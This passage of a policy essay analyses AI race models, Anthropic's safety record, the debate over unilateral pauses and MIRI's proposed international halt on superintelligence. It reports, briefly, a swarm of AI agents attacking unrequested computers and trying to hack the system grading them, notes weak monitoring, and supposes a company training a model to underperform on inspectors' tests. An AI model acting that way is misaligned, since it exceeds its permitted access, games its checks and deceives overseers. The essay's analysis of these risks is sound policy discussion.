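| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
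| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. Surprisingly, knowledge does too, because a team that knows nothing about its chances has less reason to gamble than one that can see a rival just behind it. But if each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

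In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so all of the danger comes from competition, and a second team can only increase it. This leaves out the developers whom Anthropic's founders worried about, who would be careless even without a rival because they don't believe in the danger or don't know how to avoid it.

The model allows for a team that refuses to cut corners. With two teams, full enmity, *μ* = 2 and everyone's ability known, the risk is 42%. If one team openly commits to complete safety whatever happens, a rival that is ahead can win without taking any risk, and a rival that is slightly behind cuts its safety just enough to overtake. The total risk falls to about 17%, though the careful team wins only one race in eight. The careful team makes the world safer mostly by giving its rival less reason to hurry, whereas the usual argument is that careful people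 have to win.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI outweighs the expected benefit. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise shows that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision.

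The Chicago model is more favorable to careful entrants than Armstrong's in two cases. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly and safely leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that puts safety first can also help. But both results depend on other firms believing that the careful one will stay careful. A public project doesn't have to satisfy investors, so its caution may be easier to believe. Anthropic has shareholders, and it has already withdrawn one promise because its competitors hadn't made the same one.

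In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A rich, careful developer therefore improves safety in a race of two or three firms but may reduce it in a crowded race.

In both models, each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they hold back to let safety research catch up, even without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

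Two firms can be better off racing even when the risk of disaster is alarmingly high. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if they keep to the pace of safety research. On Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the two would be better off racing together unless the chance of disaster was above about 5% a year, because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about everybody else's losses would hold back more readily. So it matters who the developers are, particularly in the middle range of risk, where one firm's known reluctance to race could decide what both do.

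The models give conflicting results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. *Information Hazards in AI Races* partly reconciles this with the 2013 result. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only in a highly decisive race, roughly one in which the team with the best score is almost sure to win. In other races, openness is probably safer, which supports letting evaluators into AI companies.

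These models give good reason to think there is some pressure to hurry, though none of them measures how much Anthropic's presence has raised or lowered anyone's risk. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals

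The second premise, that careful developers build safer systems, is easiest to examine at Anthropic, because it presents itself as the careful developer and publishes the most evidence of its own mistakes. Its August 2026 risk report, which runs to 186 pages according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers several mishaps that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For instance, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

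In October 2026 METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

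If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, nobody has yet seen whether Anthropic's care would make a powerful model friendly, and Anthropic is trying to make them more powerful. This weakens the second premise but doesn't show that it is false, because METR was judging whether the evidence was good enough. The argument for careful developers requires only that they be better than the others, so it can hold even for a company that falls far short of adequate, if that company poses, say, half as much risk as its rivals.

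Comparisons between companies are scarce. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is slight evidence that Anthropic is safer, but it comes from OpenAI's main competitor. Comparisons can also be biased against more open companies, because a company that lets outsiders investigate and publishes what they find will look worse than an equally careless one that doesn't.

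On 18 November 2026 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise the company had dropped in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

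A list of signatures is weak evidence about how a company trains its models, and people with such different views of AI are unlikely to have all signed for the same reason. The charge of inconsistency is more serious because it concerns Anthropic's public conduct, which anyone can check. In his second essay, twelve days later, Amodei answers the charge, though perhaps not deliberately. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but thinks its record supports the strategy. He says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

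That last promise has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the company decides when its condition is met. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown.

Anthropic is probably somewhat more careful than its average competitor. No rival has been shown to do better under the same scrutiny, and some of Anthropic's practices, such as letting METR publish unflattering reviews, work to its own disadvantage. But in the example above, the gap in risk has to be large enough to outweigh the extra pressure on everyone else, and there is very little evidence about the size of either. Evaluators embedded at all of the leading companies could provide more evidence within about a year if they used the same tests and could publish the results.

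### From careful companies to friendly countries

People make the same argument about countries. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and keeping key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported that in January 2026 he said again that democracies had to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

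His position has since moved towards restraint. In September he called for trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he still wanted democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The physicist Max Tegmark, who also signed the November statement, attacked the coalition plan in his 2024 essay "The Hopium Wars". He argued that the race to AGI is a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control AGI, everybody loses as soon as anyone builds it, even if the builder is a democracy. Tegmark proposed that each country restrict its own companies to controllable "tool AI", which it could do out of self-interest, because no government wants to lose control of its territory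 to a machine.

Amodei and Tegmark disagree mostly about how likely a careful coalition is to keep control. If the chance is very small, Tegmark is right regardless of how bad it would be for China to win. If it is fairly good, the answer also depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose that in an all-out race the coalition wins 80% of the time, but whoever wins has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. At a slower pace, the coalition wins only half the time, but the risk of catastrophe is 20%. As in Armstrong's model, a friendly AI built by the coalition has a value of 1, a catastrophe has a value of 0, and a controllable AI built by the rival has a value of 1 − *e*.

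Racing is then worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.2*e*), and going slower is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.5*e*). Racing is better only if *e* is above about 0.71, that is, if a world dominated by the rival would be at least about 71% as bad as a catastrophe that kills or disempowers everyone. Some people do believe this about a permanent dictatorship. But many who say that "we" must beat China have never asked themselves how the two outcomes compare, even though their argument depends on the answer.

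*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of such things. The economist Jason Furman gives another reason to doubt that the coalition has to win. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?* that Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while rogue AI would be a problem for every country.

Governments also limit how much a careful company can decide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement that has grown out of such interventions as a de facto licensing system. A government that can force a model off the market can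 presumably also demand one for its own use. If the first advanced AI obeys its owner, its character may depend more on who is in office when it is ready than on who trained it.

A government could make careless companies more careful by holding every developer to the same standard. A careful developer would then have less reason to lead, because the argument for leading depends on its rivals otherwise doing as they like. It would still be useful for showing which standards are practical.

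### Friendly to its owner

Even if a careful company builds an obedient AI, the outcome depends on what its owners want, and their ideals may be dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks argued that utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much happiness in the universe as possible, might risk human extinction to fill it with blissful AIs.

In the careful entrant example, the 30% is only the chance that the entrant's system is unfriendly. Suppose that any developer who gets a controllable AI first, careful or not, has a 20% chance of using it to take power permanently. The chance of either disaster is then 60% without the entrant and 56% with it. The entrant's care still lowers the risk, but most of the new danger comes after it succeeds.

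The fear of such an outcome also raises enmity, which makes the race itself more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, with five teams that each know only their own ability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 44%, a larger reduction than any entrant in the examples above achieves. A developer could therefore improve safety a good deal by making others less afraid of losing to it, for instance by giving outsiders a legal veto over how it uses its most powerful systems. A promise to share would do much less, because the developer could withdraw it as soon as competitors pulled ahead.

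## Whether a careful developer should stop on its own

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts had reached 100 million people after two days. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike got for his resignation from OpenAI.

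Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him, and some called his posts "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He then published an essay arguing that companies had to slow down but shouldn't stop. He wrote that if careful people didn't build AI, either humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology.

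All three men seem to think the danger is serious, yet Coxon left while the other two carried on. paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts, which is only partly right. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about the factual question of what happens to the race when one careful participant drops out. They can also disagree about whether anyone may help to build it, even if dropping out changes nothing.

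### Alexander's case against stopping alone

By early November the position was known as SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, criticized it in a LessWrong essay called "Against SURA". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. As Alexander describes them, SURA's supporters believe that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects the others to keep racing. They also think that its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for its rivals. Alexander complains that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

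Alexander's first choice is still a pause by everyone, governments included. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. If both fail, he wants those companies to build first and use their lead to work on safety, which he calls "plan C". In an earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocked people who keep answering a proposal for China and the United States to pause together by objecting that China wouldn't pause.

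In plan C, as described by Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who proposed defensive acceleration, the careful companies first get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, though by then there may be only one of them. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it just before the careless companies catch up.

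Put as premises, the argument that Mowshowitz attributes to Alexander runs roughly like this.

1. A pause by everyone would be best, but it probably won't happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones without a pause.
2. In those futures, careful companies improve the odds by being ahead and spending their lead on safety.
3. A careful company that stops alone gives up its lead while the others race on.
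4. Stopping alone doesn't make a general pause likely enough to compensate for this, and may even make one less likely.
5. Taking part in the race isn't so wrong in itself that the consequences don't matter.

So careful companies should push for a general pause and keep building until they get one.

Mowshowitz accepts the first premise and calls it Alexander's best point. He doubts Alexander's conclusion that everybody should support a pause while also preparing for plan C. He thinks the world as a whole should do both, but a particular person or group might do more good by working only on the pause.

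The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, argued that precautions are expensive and that companies can take them only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everybody would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a company that paused for a few weeks now would have plenty of time to regain its lead before the lead mattered.

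### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) disputed the premise that stopping means giving up the lead. He objected that Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause, and had admitted this deep into his essay. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and to improving its products. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again.

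The company also decides for itself what counts as pausing. Irving thinks this makes pausing alone much easier than pausing jointly, because managers can define the pause in terms of their existing teams and projects. They can tighten the definition later with other companies and governments.

A rough calculation shows why it matters that the pause can end. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if everyone pauses, a 50% chance if everyone races with the careful company in front, and a 40% chance if the careful company quits for good and the rest race. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a general pause if the careful company keeps going. Humanity then has a 54% chance of surviving if the company keeps going. Quitting for good does better only if it raises the chance of a general pause from 10% to more than 28%.

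Now suppose the company has a six-month lead and stops for six weeks before resuming, which uses up a quarter of its lead. If this lowers the chance of survival by a quarter of the ten percentage points that quitting would, the chance is 47.5% when nobody follows. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a general pause to just over 15%. If the alignment work done in those six weeks adds 2.5 points, the pause doesn't lower the chance of survival even when nobody follows.

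The result also depends on how dangerous the race is with the careful company in it.

| Survival if the careful company leads the race | Survival if it quits and the others race | Chance of a general pause needed to justify quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 48% | 14% |
| 20% | 15% | 16% |
| 20% | 20% | Anything above 10% |

The last row describes people who think that alignment is close to hopeless without a pause. For them, a careful company in the lead adds nothing, so even a slightly better chance of a general pause is worth having. Alexander lists such pessimism among the beliefs that would make SURA reasonable. Mowshowitz respects the pessimists' arguments but isn't fully convinced by them.

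The gap between the first two columns may also be smaller than it looks. Followers catch up partly by copying the leader, so they have less to copy if it stops. A leader that keeps going leaves everyone less time, as Mowshowitz stresses, because its followers also reach dangerous AI sooner.

### When rivals would follow

Whether one company's pause spreads depends mostly on how dangerous its rivals think the race is. Suppose a rival cares only about winning. If it joins the pause, it has a 50% chance of winning later and a 10% risk of a disaster that would make winning worthless, so its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If it races on while the careful company stays stopped, its chance of winning rises to 80% but the risk of disaster is *d*, so its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.8 × (1 − *d*). The rival should therefore join the pause only if it believes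 *d* is above about 44%, and few executives believe the risk from their own company is that high.

Two changes make the rival easier to persuade. If it knows that the careful company will resume within weeks, racing on might raise its chance of winning only to 60%, so it should follow if it believes *d* is above 25%. The threshold also falls to 25% if the careful company stops for good but the rival values that company's success half as much as its own. The threat to resume therefore protects the lead and also reduces what a rival can gain by ignoring the pause.

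This works only on rivals that would prefer a joint pause to a race but keep racing because they fear being the only one to stop. A rival that sees little danger will use the six weeks to gain ground. In 2023, a commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* made this objection about both companies and countries, writing that a halt by one of them isn't credible without assurances and helps the least responsible competitors most.

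The answer also depends on whether "one developer" means a company or a country. If the US government stopped all American developers at once, none of them would lose customers to another American company, and the pause would use up their lead over China rather than their much shorter leads over one another.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has since taken a smaller step, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. No incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

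*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He explained that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over China.

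A developer that pauses may recover some of the time it loses, because chips keep arriving while a training run waits, and the run can then be larger or faster when it starts. This helps a company worried about its lead, but it also means that a six-week delay may add less than six weeks before the dangerous stage, and that the dangerous stage itself may go by faster.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in the debut, the largest initial public offering on record. So even a company with new shareholders can postpone its most important project for safety, at least briefly.

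Reassigning staff resembles Irving's plan, but the delay doesn't test that plan, because Anthropic didn't make resuming depend on what its competitors did. Amodei also still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Even if other companies ignore the delay, which Anthropic planned to end in January anyway, they might respond differently to an explicit offer.

### What the pausing company could observe

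A company that tried Irving's plan would have to judge within weeks or months whether it was working. Statements of support are poor evidence because a company can make them while training its next model at full speed. One such statement came from OpenAI, which echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, according to the headline above Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

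New releases are also a misleading sign of whether a rival is racing. A rival could stop all training today and still release models it had already trained, or race in private and release nothing. Better evidence would be whether it had postponed a planned training run, moved chips from training to serving customers, or reassigned its researchers. Outsiders can hardly see any of this, but evaluators working inside the company can. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages the whole industry to let such evaluators in. The accord doesn't cover Chinese companies.

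Even good evidence that a rival has slowed down doesn't show that the pause caused it, since the rival may have been short of chips. If a competitor instead starts a larger training run than it had planned, hires the paused company's researchers and wins its customers, it is easier to tell that the pause is only giving it the lead.

Irving uses this uncertainty to argue against Alexander's preferred kind of restraint, in which companies agree to pause if the others do. Such an agreement commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, and companies tend not to act on evidence like that. OpenAI's old promise to stop and assist a more careful project had the same weakness. A conditional agreement seems easier to get than a pause by one company, since the company gives up nothing until the others agree. But a pause by one company is easier to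 carry out, because its board only has to order it to stop training.

Irving's own plan doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, because the company, having paused, still has to decide whether the others have followed. But if the evidence is unclear, it stays paused until somebody decides otherwise, whereas a company that had only promised to pause if others did would keep racing. Commercial pressure would probably lead the paused company to resume early. It could make the judgement easier by publishing a test in advance, for example that it will resume on 1 March unless evaluators confirm that two named competitors have not started a larger training run.

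### What resignations achieve

Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, contrary to Alexander's premise that the attention they get isn't worth what the careful companies lose. Coxon's case shows that one resignation can get attention. His resignation is also more convincing than a post by somebody who stays, because leaving was costly. He quit two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

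It is harder to show that the attention changed what anyone did. Amodei published his call to slow down within days of the resignation and delayed a training run within three months, but he wrote that events since the summer had convinced him. In July, before Coxon left, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had also signed a statement about pacing. The resignation may have led Amodei to act sooner or strengthened the position of people inside Anthropic who already wanted to slow down, but nobody outside the company can separate these influences.

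Amodei's theory gives some reason to expect an effect. He says employers respond to the reasons people join a competitor. If so, they should also respond to the reasons people leave, especially when those reasons reach a hundred million readers.

The loss to a careful company depends on who quits. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his leaving took nothing away from alignment research. If Hubinger and his team left, Anthropic would probably keep building AI with fewer people looking for ways to make it safe. Alexander's objection therefore applies much more strongly to asking alignment researchers to quit than to asking pretraining researchers to do so. Mowshowitz concedes that extreme forms of SURA could damage plan C. He expects reasonable forms to help even plan C on balance, but he isn't sure.

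### Who gets to be the careful one

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to plan C itself. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. He writes that Alexander's plan sounds much wiser and more reluctant but is basically the same in practice. On his reading, the argument in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and that we are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do.

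Buterin uses one of Alexander's own essays against him. In the 2010s, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Argument favors people who are right, at least in good conditions, because it is easier to make a good case for something true. If everybody fights with weapons of the second kind, the right side wins only by coincidence. Buterin puts plan C in the second kind, since building first works just as well for a company that is wrong about its own virtue. He adds that in many conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right, and that each can ruin the world by showing the other no mercy.

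Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander says he fully supports bargains in which both sides gain, so his first two choices are both pauses by agreement. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on one, but he never thought people should respond to a failed bargain by pressing the better side to surrender.

Buterin seems right about how plan C looks to everyone else. A Chinese laboratory can't tell whether an American company means to use its lead for safety or for domination, so it has the same reason to hurry in either case. But the two plans would have different results if the careful companies kept their promises, because a company would lower the risk by stopping just short of superintelligence to work on alignment, but not by using the time to extend its power.

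Plan C therefore depends heavily on that promise, and it requires the company to pause at the worst time, when its AI would be most valuable, its rivals closest to something dangerous, and its government probably most interested. If only one careful company were left, it would also have to stop alone, which Alexander opposes today. So he and Irving disagree more about when a careful company should pause by itself than about whether it ever should.

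There is a case for pausing late. Researchers can study the dangerous systems instead of weaker ones, and they may have much better AI to help them. If AI made alignment research ten times as productive, six weeks of it then would be worth more than a year at today's pace. But this assumes that the researchers can trust the AI's help before they have solved alignment, and that the company recognises the critical point before passing it. An early pause gets less work done, but it shows whether the company can stop at all. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that it can, although a few months earlier it had dropped a formal promise to pause.

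### What one may take part in

Apart from whether stopping makes a catastrophe less likely, Mowshowitz argues that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and needs "a damn good reason" not to. He doesn't consider himself a deontologist (someone who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks building such a thing looks wrong by that standard.

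Suppose the risk of extinction is 30% if a careful company takes part in the race and 32% if it doesn't. If only consequences matter, the company should take part, because reducing the risk to eight billion people by two percentage points saves 160 million lives on average. Someone who believes in a strict duty will reply that the company would be putting billions of people in mortal danger without their consent, and that other companies' willingness to do worse doesn't give it permission to do so.

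A strict duty rules out plan C. It also rules out Irving's plan, in which a company resumes training if nobody joins its pause. It might even rule out moving staff to products, if the revenue pays for the next model. Irving defends pausing by its consequences, so somebody who quits on principle can't rely on his defence. The weaker duty requires only a very good reason, and Alexander's argument would be one if its factual premises were true. The evidence about leads and rivals therefore matters under the weaker duty.

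Alexander offered analogies for supporting the lesser of two evils. He thinks both major American parties are full of bad people who lie, but he supports the Democrats and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. He wishes nobody had nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

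Pace answered with his own analogies. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is preparing to do it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, one country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can seize power by threatening to use them, and a second country races to do the same first. Pace asks whether a government that has foiled the first plot should reward the second or punish it too. He also imagines a deadly, addictive social network and a competitor that is just as deadly, but whose owners intend to fix it once everyone has joined.

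Pace has found a weakness in Alexander's list. If the Democrats win an election or Ukraine wins the war, the victory doesn't itself cause the disaster their supporters feared. But if a careful company wins the race to superintelligence and has made a mistake, everyone dies, just as they would have if a careless company had won. Nuclear weapons come closest to AI in this respect, but a country can keep them for decades without using them, whereas a company builds AI in order to run it.

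But Pace's first two analogies leave out the hardest part of the dispute, which is that a company deciding whether to quit alone has rivals that are still racing. In one, the government has already dealt with the cartels when it decides what to do about the citizens, and in the other, the other country's nuclear plot has already failed. Of course the government should then stop the second group too. These analogies are good arguments for action by a government that can stop everybody. The last analogy on his list is closer to the decision a single employee faces. In it, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety, and Pace asks whether an employee should stay.

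Amodei would deny that Anthropic is building a doomsday device. He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that careful developers can make the risk very small. If that is true of Anthropic's own systems, the duty applies to the company weakly or not at all, since people accept very small risks from many technologies. But Hubinger had said in September that the company had no plan yet, and paddo reports that Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%. Most people wouldn't call that a very small risk, though the figure covers everyone's AI and Anthropic's own share could be much lower.

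Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible doesn't depend on others stopping too. Taken literally, it means the company would quit alone above some level of risk, even if authoritarian states kept developing AI. He and Coxon would then both accept a limit on what they may take part in, but disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it. The relevant evidence is about Anthropic's own models and whether its methods would reveal a dangerous one, not how fast its rivals are moving.

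## Whether everyone could be made to stop or slow down

A careful developer that stops alone has to worry about rivals that continue. Most of that worry would go away if every developer stopped or slowed down together. Governments would then be holding back other AI systems, so nobody would need a friendly first system to do it. In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed the idea because he thought it needed everyone's cooperation, but his institute now campaigns for it.

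### A ban, a halt and a slowdown

People who call for a "pause" can mean quite different things.

| | What inspectors have to detect | How long enforcement has to last | What people do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Any attempt to build superintelligence | For ever | Nothing in particular |
| Halt until safety is shown | Large training runs and forbidden research | Until somebody can show that it's safe to go on | Solve alignment, mostly without stronger AI |
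| Slowdown | How capable each new model is | For a planned period, perhaps ten years | Solve alignment with help from the AI they allow |

A permanent ban meets the prevention goal for as long as it holds, but people give up the benefits of superintelligence during that time. If the ban has even a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century.

A halt needs a condition for ending it, and if that condition is never met, the halt becomes a permanent ban. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Over 50,000 people signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

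A slowdown restricts companies less than a halt does, but it is harder for inspectors to enforce. Inspectors enforcing a halt only have to detect that a company is training a model on thousands of chips. If companies may keep training but only at a limited pace, inspectors have to measure how capable the resulting model is, and a company could train its model to do badly on their tests.

### How MIRI came to call for a halt

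In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave the reasons in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The institute thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, but events such as the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, which gave Bourgon "a glimmer of hope". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also describes growing pessimism about alignment and more hope, "relatively speaking", for agreements between governments. A month later, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

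MIRI still aimed to prevent a catastrophe, but its estimates had changed. To prefer a halt over building a friendly AI first, MIRI only had to think a halt was more likely than solving alignment in time, even if it thought a halt was unlikely.

Yudkowsky had thought computers were too widespread to control, but the leading models turned out to need thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of factories can make. As long as that remains true, a halt would have to restrict far fewer people than he expected.

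MIRI hasn't given up on making the first superintelligence friendly, but would put it off for decades. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would prefer humanity to enhance its own intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

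One reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical research. No government had agreed to a halt by December 2026, so the reader may turn out to be right about MIRI's influence. But discouraging technical research matters less if, as MIRI believes, that research was not going to succeed in time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 paper by MIRI's researchers, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It rates the risks of each as follows, where "lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a harmful regime.

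| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage between countries | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 plan, except that a government is in charge. MIRI now considers it unacceptably dangerous.

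The ratings come from people who already favoured a halt. A more useful idea in the paper is the "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that would let governments stop AI development. People who see no need for a halt today may still want governments to be able to order one, for instance in case terrorists learn to use AI to make weapons. Even according to the paper, a halt is difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy, because somebody still has to decide how to end it.

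### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what MIRI's halt might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country, because a partial halt wouldn't last. They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

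The agreement limits the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Training that uses less than 10²² FLOP is free of restrictions.

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train a model with that much compute under the agreement. People could keep using the models they already had.

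Verification has three steps. First, intelligence agencies and police find the existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition then tracks new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Finally, inspectors with physical access to the data centres check what the chips are doing. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

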